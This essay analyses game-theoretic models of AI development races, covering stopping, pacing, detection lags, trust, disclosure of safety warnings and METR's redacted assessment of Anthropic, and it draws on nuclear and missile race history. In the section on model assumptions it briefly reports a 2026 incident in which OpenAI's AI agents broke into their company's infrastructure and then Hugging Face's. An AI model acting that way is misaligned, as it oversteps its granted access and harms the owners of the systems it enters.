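In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms that would all prefer to slow down find it so hard. In their model, two identical firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm, and it disappears once both have stopped.

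At every moment, a firm weighs how fast further development would raise its profits against the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. In one of the paper's examples, a firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate β = 0.3. The share follows the same formula as the chance of winning in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with γ = 1 replacing decisiveness, m. The hazard starts at λ₀ = 0.2 and grows at a rate κ = 0.4.

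While the firms are level, each has half the market, and further development raises its profits at a rate of β + γ/2 = 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 at time ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4, or about 3.5. From then on, a firm would stop even if its rival stayed where it was. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops at 3.5, its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. A monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival never got started, has less of the market left to win, so it stops earlier, at about 1.9. When the firms can see each other stop immediately, the more advanced one always ends up between 1.9 and 3.5.

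The paper's formulas also imply how likely a disaster is before each point.

| Stopping point | Time | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms if they had to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

The firms cannot reach the first of these just by watching each other. If one stopped at 1.0, the other would carry on to about 2.3 and take 79 per cent of the market, and each would rather be the one that carries on. At these values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both go all the way to the ceiling, so perfect knowledge of a rival's pace limits this race only at a very dangerous level.

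The firms are safer overall if the technology is more dangerous from the start, because both know about the danger and stop sooner. Raising λ₀ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling to 1.7 and reduces the chance of disaster by the time they reach it from 78 per cent to 63 per cent.

### When the news arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag, so that when a firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm's technology stops improving, the rival takes its customers, and the danger continues because the rival has not stopped.

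In their numerical example, a year of development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 per cent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 per cent. Firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. The hazard rate is constant at 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing. Each firm would like to stop immediately, provided the other did too.

If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain. Neither firm gains by stopping alone, because its rival would probably not find out before the disaster. There are still other equilibria in which both stop. In the example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average lag exceeds 15 years. The threshold is this high because stopping together is worth about ten years of current profits, while racing forever is worth little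 more than one. If each firm is sure the other will act sensibly, even slow monitoring would be enough for both to stop.

With faster news, no equilibrium has both firms racing forever, but each would now like to stop second, because a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped ends up with slightly better technology. Both may therefore keep racing past the ceiling for a while. Faster news reduces the advantage of stopping second, while every extra week of racing still endangers both. Fudenberg and Koh show that once monitoring is fast, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in learning that a rival has stopped.

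### Trust and the timing of a stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and measure trust by the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational.

Two rational firms can both stop on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news that a rival has stopped makes going first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes a common date harder to keep, because each firm is more tempted to let the date pass and stop only once it has proof that its rival did. If proof takes four years to arrive, waiting for it means four more years of danger, and the firm does better to keep to the date. A one-year wait is more tempting, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

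The table gives the levels of trust that matter in the same example.

| Average detection lag | Both always race if trust is below | Going first can pay if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |

With a lag of two years, firms whose trust is below 9 per cent race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop together immediately or race forever, and neither is willing to stop first. Above 17 per cent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out, which makes endless racing between two rational firms unlikely. If each gives the other a 50 per cent chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

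If trust is instead 10 per cent, a partial improvement in transparency can be worse than none. With a two-year lag, the firms can still stop together. If better monitoring cuts the lag to one year, racing is the only outcome. If it cuts the lag to six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the firms can stop again.

How worrying this is depends on how low trust is. In the example, if trust is above about 12 per cent, there is always an equilibrium in which the firms stop, however quickly or slowly news arrives. But the trust thresholds depend heavily on the discount rate. The paper's general analysis assumes a rate above 25 per cent for these payoffs, and the example does not meet that assumption. At 30 per cent the same pattern appears, but the levels of trust below which both firms always race rise to 16, 19, 25 and 20 per cent.

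Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, that a slowdown would need both a way for companies to share information about their AI development and tools to verify it, much as nuclear arms control did. The model supports this if verification is quick. It gives less support to verification that takes a year or so to confirm a rival's pause when the companies hardly trust each other to begin with.

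### Slowing down without stopping

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms race, slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at a constant fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. There is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Pacing means both firms advance at speed g.

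Suppose, for illustration, that g is 0.5, that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 per cent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 per cent, and that the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow by an extra 10 per cent a year (0.5 × (50 − 30)). If the hazard is below 10 per cent a year, the extra growth is worth the risk to both firms, and they cannot sustain pacing however well they observe each other.

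A leader that slows to half speed against a rival that never slows gives up 25 per cent growth a year (half of 50). If the hazard is above 25 per cent, the leader is still better off slowing down for a time. Pacing is then an equilibrium, and always racing is not.

Between 10 and 25 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that paces until a racing rival catches up earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start.

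These cutoffs show what profit-seeking firms would do, which may be far from what is good for everyone else. In the model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A firm that also cared about harm to the public would be willing to pace at a lower hazard.

Pacing also has to begin before the firms get far ahead of safety research. After that, a pause would have to last so long, with the danger continuing throughout, that the firms would rather keep racing.

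### What a hidden model is worth to a cheat

AI companies use some models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming each firm's progress stays hidden for a time L. A firm that secretly abandons pacing develops at full speed while its rival continues at a fraction g of full speed, so by the time the rival notices, the cheat has a lead of L(1 − g). If L is six months and g is 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The rival then races too, but it cannot go faster than the cheat, so the lead lasts.

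In the middle range of hazards, pacing is an equilibrium only if L is short enough. The next table applies the paper's condition to the illustrative numbers above.

| Hazard per year when ahead of safety research | Longest hidden period that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 55 months |

A six-month delay in seeing a rival's progress would prevent pacing if the hazard were 11 per cent, but not if it were 12. Firms need to find out about each other's progress quickly when the hazard is only just large enough to make pacing attractive, but can tolerate long delays when it is larger, because cheating would then be too risky.

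Faster safety research helps even more than faster disclosure in this example. With a hazard of 11 per cent, raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 extends the longest tolerable lag from four months to about four and a half years, because a cheat gains less on a rival moving at 70 per cent of full speed. Sharing safety findings might have this effect if it sped up everyone's safety research. But a finding that only made the technology less dangerous could remove the firms' reason to pace, as it would if it cut the hazard from 12 to 9 per cent.

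Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release. A company might, for example, permanently host an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models. By shortening L, the lag before its rival sees its progress, the company gives up the chance to cheat unseen, so the rival can pace with less fear. A shorter lag makes pacing possible but does not ensure it, because it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, however short the lag.

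In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where firms choose only once, a firm that promises to go slower has to bind itself before the race starts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can promise to go slower for only as long as its rival does, which is a much easier promise to make.

A more far-reaching proposal, internal model transparency, would require a company that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies. Its main purpose is to make automated AI research less attractive. A company that built the best research model could no longer keep the benefit to itself, and its rivals could use that model while spending their money on other things.

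The proposal would shorten L and reduce what a cheat could gain from it. But it would reveal nothing about a model still in training. If training lasted two months, a cheat at g = 0.5 could still gain one month of full-speed progress. Companies might also offer rivals a weakened version or charge absurdly high prices, and regulators would need far more technical expertise than they now have to prevent this. In the short run, the proposal could speed up the race by helping laggards catch up. Companies would also keep building better coding models, because customers pay well for them.

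### Less time to react

Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a given lag becomes more harmful the longer a pause lasts, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as equally harmful whenever it occurs. In Gan's scenario, two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The later one of them secretly resumes, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to make the same progress.

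The laggard in the scenario starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months. The other country therefore has less time to discover cheating and respond as the pause continues, so both have to pay for more monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the time to respond falls below about seven months, which happens in month 19 of the pause.

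The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but if it cost twice as much, the two countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start. If both countries continued safety research and could verify each other's, the original 19 months would extend to about 25. All of these periods are far shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would halt frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

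These dates depend on assumed values for each country's gains and the cost of monitoring, so they are not forecasts. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman emphasise, that inspections help an attacker. Including that danger would presumably make the agreement harder to sustain.

In the scenario, a laggard that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two countries therefore need a good idea of the capability gap and of each other's computing power to tell how quickly they would have to detect a breach.

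### What the models take for granted

In both of their papers, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms with the same abilities and the same way of making money. The argument for a ceiling extends to more firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. The results about trust cover only two firms, and trust would be harder to maintain in a larger group, because the danger remains if even one firm never stops.

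*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development ends. If a finished system remained dangerous, stopping would protect a firm's profits much less. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms would then respond to how fast the danger was growing instead of how large it was. With the numbers from the market-share example, the ceiling disappears, though a monopolist would still stop at about 3.0.

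*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets existing systems remain dangerous, but when it adds hidden models, it assumes they cause no harm until release. Clark describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's own infrastructure and then into that of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If models are dangerous before release, rivals have a reason to want early disclosure even when nobody is cheating.

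Finally, the model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, which real developers do not. Suppose again that pacing requires a hazard of at least 10 per cent a year. If one firm believes the hazard is 20 per cent and the other believes it is 5, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first will see it as a rival that never stops. Learning about each other's pace sooner would not help them. They would need to compare their evidence about the hazard, and if that persuaded the cautious firm that it was 5 per cent, both would race.

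## What a developer chooses to reveal and what rivals infer

To compare their evidence about a hazard, two firms must show each other what they have found, and each may prefer not to. The models discussed so far take what rivals know as given. In practice, a developer usually decides whether to release its information, and rivals can also learn from that decision.

### When silence gives a developer away

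Economists call a disclosure verifiable if the sender can withhold the evidence but cannot fake it, as with a test score certified by an outside evaluator. Suppose a developer's score could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants to look strong. If its rival assumes that a silent developer has an average score of 50, any developer above 50 does better to publish. Those that stay silent then average 25, so developers above 25 publish too, and so on down to zero. This process, called unravelling, is why a weak state that bluffs in a crisis can go undetected only while strong states also keep quiet. If developers want to look weak, the lowest scorers publish first, and the rival concludes that anyone who stays silent is strong.

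*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. When one firm in the model applies for a patent, a rival that has independently made the same discovery can prove it at no cost and has a strong incentive to do so. A rival that does not object therefore reveals that it has not made the discovery.

Unravelling stops early if publishing a score has a downside for the developer. If getting a score certified is as bad for a developer as looking ten points weaker, developers that score below 20 stay silent. Unravelling also stops early if the rival can't tell whether the developer has a score. If half of all developers never took the test, those that scored below about 41 can stay silent without revealing that they took it.

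The rival also has to know whether the developer wants to seem more or less capable than it is. An AI company may want customers to think it is ahead and competitors to think it is not. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. A competitor might take this as a sign of an unusually capable model, an awkward safety finding or a wish to avoid delay, and the refusal alone gives it little reason to prefer one explanation.

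### Showing a lead or hiding it

In research on patent races, a firm may reveal a breakthrough to persuade its rival to give up, or hide it to keep the rival from trying harder.

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not revealed one. Suppose winning is worth 100 and the rival must spend another 30 to stay in the race. The rival stays if it thinks it has a 35 per cent chance of winning, but leaves if news of the breakthrough lowers that estimate to 20 per cent. If staying costs only 10, the rival stays in both cases, so the firm gains nothing by revealing the breakthrough.

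A later version of the paper, by Kocourek and Kováč (2026), examines when news of a milestone discourages a rival. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) add that a milestone can also encourage the rival by showing that the goal is feasible. According to Ding's account of their work, firms disclose a milestone when the discouraging effect is stronger than the encouraging one.

Kim and Poggi's model shows why a firm might hide a breakthrough. Suppose that an existing method takes ten years on average to produce the product, while a faster method takes four years to discover and another three to use. Both firms start by looking for the faster method. Once one firm finds it, the other has a 21 per cent chance of winning if it keeps looking and a 23 per cent chance if it switches to the old method. It can switch only if it knows about the discovery, so the leader does slightly better by saying nothing. A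 rival that can react also needs a licence to use the discovery less, and will pay less for one.

Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects a secret inventor's right to keep using an invention after someone else patents it. When the prize is moderate or the protection is weak, they patent and license the discovery instead. AI seems closer to the conditions for concealment, because the prize could be enormous and a laboratory that keeps a training method secret probably runs little risk of losing the right to use it.

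A leader has more reason to reveal an insurmountable lead than a narrow one, because rivals give up only if they think they can no longer win anything worth competing for. Commercial AI rivals would be difficult to discourage, because the company in second place can still earn a great deal. A government that thinks losing would be a disaster would be even harder to discourage.

Publishing is not always a sign of strength. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, argue that leaders and laggards may both publish findings to prolong a race. A patent has to go beyond what is already public, so each publication increases the progress needed to win one. This motive applies poorly to AI, because developers don't need a patent to win.

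### A warning that hints at progress

In these models, a firm decides whether to reveal its progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), the economist Haotian Ding considers a laboratory that wants to disclose a danger but may reveal its progress by doing so.

A laboratory testing its model sometimes finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into widely used software. If it publishes a warning, defenders can repair the software. The warning proves only that the danger exists, but a rival may also infer that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival then either keeps to its schedule or starts its next research effort early, which Ding calls pursuit. It has a reason to catch up if it suspects it is behind, but the confirmed danger is a reason not to hurry, since an accident would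 harm the rival too.

Let q now be the probability that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced, and u the probability above which the rival prefers to accelerate. If the rival pursues it, an advanced laboratory loses K<sub>H</sub>, and a less advanced one loses K<sub>L</sub>, which is smaller because it has less of a lead to lose. A laboratory that publishes gains b, which includes its own benefit from a lower risk of accident and any subsidy or publicity. Publishing also takes effort, for instance to validate the finding and remove sensitive details. The effort required varies from case to case and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and C.

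Suppose q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K<sub>H</sub> = 3, K<sub>L</sub> = 1, C = 10 and b = 1.15. If the rival never reacted to warnings, both kinds of laboratory would publish them equally often. A warning would then have a 60 per cent chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, and the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated after a warning, advanced laboratories would stop publishing them, because a reward of 1.15 does not make up for a loss of 3. Only less advanced laboratories would then publish warnings, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

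In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after a quarter of warnings. An advanced laboratory publishes if its cost is below 1.15 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.40, which happens 4 per cent of the time. A less advanced one publishes if its cost is below 1.15 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.90, which happens 9 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 laboratories with dangerous findings, 600 are advanced and issue 24 warnings, while the other 400 issue 36. A warning therefore has a 40 per cent chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, which leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and keeping to its schedule.

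More generally, if q is above u, the probability of pursuit after a warning is b divided by

K<sub>H</sub> + (1 − q)u(K<sub>H</sub> − K<sub>L</sub>)/(q − u),

up to a maximum of 1. The expression equals 4.6 here, and 1.15/4.6 is 0.25. If q is no higher than u, warnings do not cause pursuit at all.

In the example, 940 of the 1,000 findings stay secret. Laboratories don't have to publish everything to stop rivals from assuming the worst, because publishing has drawbacks and a silent laboratory may have found nothing dangerous. The rival keeps to its schedule when it hears nothing.

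If b is 1 or less, there is also an equilibrium in which no laboratory issues a warning, because each expects its rival to take any warning as a sign of an advanced project and accelerate. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because a less advanced laboratory loses less if its rival accelerates, and so has more reason to issue a warning. A rival that understands this should attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced laboratory and not react.

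### Paying for more warnings

A government that wants more warnings could subsidise them. The table shows the effect of doubling the reward in the example, for 1,000 laboratories with dangerous findings.

| | b = 1.15 | b = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from advanced laboratories | 24 | 48 |
| Warnings from less advanced laboratories | 36 | 72 |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 40% | 40% |
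| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 25% | 50% |
| Times the rival accelerates | 15 | 60 |

The rival accelerates four times as often, because there are twice as many warnings and each is twice as likely to make it accelerate. Yet it still believes that 40 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories. If it kept accelerating after only a quarter of warnings, the larger reward would lead advanced laboratories to send 93 warnings and the others 82. Advanced laboratories would then send 53 per cent of warnings, and the rival would want to accelerate after every one. It therefore accelerates more often, until enough advanced laboratories stop sending warnings to bring their share back to 40 per cent.

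An official who checked only the published warnings would find them accurate and from the same mix of laboratories as before, and could miss that the subsidy had intensified the race. To notice this, the official would have to compare rivals' behaviour with the schedules they had set before the warnings.

The belief stays at exactly 40 per cent only because the example has one rival with a known threshold. If rivals' costs of accelerating differ, a higher reward makes warnings a slightly better sign of progress. Ding shows that reporting and pursuit still rise together.

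### When warnings make accidents less likely

Whether a warning reduces the risk of a shared disaster depends on how much it helps defenders and how often the rival responds by accelerating. In Ding's numerical illustration, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and the rival's acceleration raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces risk on average if the rival accelerates less than 75 per cent of the time.

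The next table combines those two figures with the example above. The last column averages over all dangerous findings, including those that laboratories keep secret.

| Reward (b) | Findings published | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4% | 16% | −0.09 |
| 1.15 | 6% | 25% | −0.12 |
| 1.725 | 9% | 38% | −0.14 |
| 2.3 | 12% | 50% | −0.12 |
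| 3.45 | 18% | 75% | 0 |
| 4.6 | 24% | 100% | +0.24 |

Doubling the reward from 1.15 to 2.3 doubles the number of warnings without making anyone safer. Once the reward exceeds 3.45, it would be better if laboratories could not issue warnings.

A laboratory that would lose 25 in an accident gets a reward of 0.75 without any subsidy, since 3 per cent of 25 is 0.75. It gains from a warning only by becoming less likely to suffer an accident itself, so it would not spend money validating the finding and put up with pursuit unless it expected the warning to reduce that risk overall. Everyone faces the same accident, so a warning that is worthwhile for the laboratory also makes others safer. Ding proves that such purely voluntary warnings always lower the risk compared with no warnings. A modest subsidy can lower it further if the laboratory would lose little from an accident, because it then has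 too little reason to warn others.

The proof does not cover a company that profits from a warning in some other way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos as "fear-based marketing". If such publicity is valuable, a company might publish a warning even though it makes an accident more likely overall. It might also publish one that protects its own customers while the faster race endangers other people.

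Compulsory publication would remove the selection that makes rivals discount warnings. In the example, a warning would then have a 60 per cent chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, and the rival would accelerate every time. Acceleration would add 4 percentage points to the risk of an accident and defenders' use of the warning would remove 3, so each dangerous finding would raise the risk by 1 point. If defenders could remove 5 points instead, each finding would lower the risk by 1 point, compared with about a quarter of a point under voluntary publication with b = 1.15. The case for compulsion is therefore much better when defenders have an effective fix ready.

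### Telling defenders but not rivals

A laboratory could instead warn defenders in confidence. If all reports were confidential and none leaked, the rival would have no warnings to react to. With a reward of 2.3, laboratories would report 23 per cent of their dangerous findings instead of 12 per cent. If confidential reports were as useful to defenders as public ones, the accident risk would fall by 0.69 percentage points instead of 0.12.

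Confidential reports will often be less useful than public ones. A laboratory can tell a few software makers about a flaw in private, but it can't alert everyone who runs the software without rivals hearing about it. So Ding also considers laboratories that can choose between the two.

Suppose a public warning is still worth 2.3 to the laboratory and a confidential report is worth 2.0, because the confidential report lowers the accident risk by only 1.8 points. Among laboratories that report, the less advanced do so publicly, while the advanced split almost evenly between public and confidential reports. The rival now accelerates after 10 per cent of public warnings instead of 50 per cent, and the number of reports per 1,000 findings rises from 120 to about 208. The accident risk falls by 0.49 points, about four times as much as with public warnings alone.

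In the model, public warnings remain as strong a sign of progress even when some advanced laboratories report in private. If the chance that a public warning came from an advanced laboratory fell below 40 per cent, the rival would stop reacting, and advanced laboratories would return to the more valuable public channel.

The private option also makes subsidies safer. An advanced laboratory compares the two channels, so the probability of pursuit depends on the difference between their rewards (0.3/3 in the example). Subsidizing both equally leaves that difference unchanged, so it encourages more reports without increasing pursuit per public warning. All of this assumes that confidential reports stay confidential.

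### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In a recent case, a company tried to separate what the public learns from what its rivals can use. From August to October 2026, METR, an evaluation organisation, spent more than eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and studying internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

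*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on the site Bot Mutiny, reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

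Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

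These terms stopped Anthropic from concealing that it had withheld evidence. Competitors know that the evidence exists, that it mattered to METR's conclusions, and that Anthropic thinks it would help them. They also know what kinds of data METR saw. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these included computing power for different kinds of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

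The headline result is useful to a competitor even without the evidence behind it. A laboratory that is improving more slowly learns that it is probably falling behind. Mowshowitz also notes that METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. These disclosures create what Bostrom described as an idea hazard, because a competitor that doubted whether automating its research would be worthwhile now has a reason to invest more in it, even without knowing how Anthropic did it.

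The redactions did more to protect Anthropic's methods than to discourage rivals from trying to catch up. In Ding's model, a rival accelerates because it believes there is a lead worth chasing, and METR's estimate supports that belief more directly than a safety warning would. The assessment does not show how competitors responded.

Competitors could also infer too much from redactions. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. But METR cautions that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. Anthropic would have wanted to hide useful technical details whether or not they pointed to faster progress.

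An earlier Anthropic disclosure shows how much an accurate statement can conceal. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

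By the logic of unravelling, a reader who was sure that Anthropic wanted to look slow would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean just under two. But a company that sells AI also has reasons to look fast, so readers could not be sure. How close the figure was to two mattered for safety as well as competition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

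A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the same grounds as before, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the MP who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the evidence but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

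Anthropic had already given METR access to evidence that outsiders cannot see, so outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement about it. If Members of Parliament could also see the evidence, they could check whether it supports the conclusions and decide whether to legislate, though every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Another option is to publish results for several companies together. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to combine assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry. Governments could then learn how fast the frontier was advancing without learning which company was advancing fastest. But if only two companies took part and METR published their average, each could work out the other's result from its own.

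## Evidence from the nuclear, missile and space races

Governments in past weapons races knew very different amounts about their rivals, and declassified records now show how wrong some of them were. Emery-Xu and colleagues use several of these races to illustrate their model. The four episodes most relevant to transparency are the race against a German atomic bomb that did not exist, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and South Africa's secret nuclear weapons.

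### The German bomb

Many scientists on the Manhattan Project believed they were racing to build an atomic bomb before Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But by mid-1942 German officials had concluded that Germany could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and German physicists never even built a working reactor. The Americans did not know this and kept expanding their project, which by 1944 took up 0.4 per cent of US GDP.

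The United States was therefore far ahead of a rival it thought might be level or in front. Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a bomb might be possible. In 1947 Newsweek quoted him as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat later recalled that the reason he heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity, and that others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. The US government also had a nearly finished weapon on which it had spent a fortune. The same news might have kept the project small in 1942, but by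 late 1944 the project no longer depended on fear of a German bomb.

Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that some worry remained until the first test. They attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. That may be true of the earlier years, but the test took place in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

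They also use the project to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they were spending far more and sharing far less. This fits the idea that states take more risks once they think a small lead will decide the race. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which would have encouraged spending and secrecy anyway.

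### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then exaggerated how many it had. In February 1959 he declared that his country had organized their mass production. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to a history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode.

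The first Soviet ICBM was so unwieldy that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one site. At the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali explained that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces and wait for better missiles. Khrushchev bluffed about his missile strength because he feared that the Americans would exploit his weakness. A Soviet spy in the Pentagon, William Whalen, had access to American intelligence estimates, so Khrushchev could check whether the bluff was working. The Soviet Union therefore knew the size of the gap at a time when the United States did not.

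The table shows how American estimates of Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 changed. The first row comes from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the second from a September 1961 memorandum in the State Department Office of the Historian's collection. The third comes from a secret estimate in the same collection, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

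| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force 200, CIA 150, Army and Navy 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) |
| Historians' figure | 4 |

The Army and Navy's estimates of Soviet missile numbers came closest in 1960, but few people took them seriously. At the forum, the journalist Fred Kaplan said that others suspected the two services of playing down the threat because money for new missiles would go to the Air Force. The Air Force had the opposite incentive. Secret flights by U-2 spy planes gave President Eisenhower better evidence than his critics had, but for years he could not publish it without revealing the flights. The Soviet Union exposed them by shooting down a U-2 in May 1960, but the photographs had not settled how many missiles it had deployed. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that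 year on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

Satellites settled most of the argument. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, who was spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Bird and Bird point out that analysts had to prove a negative, so they needed pictures of every place where the Soviet Union might have put missiles.

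Even then, the Air Force's intelligence chief predicted about 250 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, while the other agencies predicted 75 to 125. Kaplan recalled Air Force briefings, some as late as the 1970s, in which generals showed photographs of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggested that it might contain an ICBM. Better evidence greatly narrowed the disagreement, but people with a strong interest in one answer could still argue for it.

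### Why the United States kept building

In September 1961, when the new estimate was ready, the United States had 122 ICBMs and submarine-launched Polaris missiles. That month Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended increasing the total to 1,887 by 1967. He credited the Soviet Union with only 25 to 50 ICBM launchers in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*.

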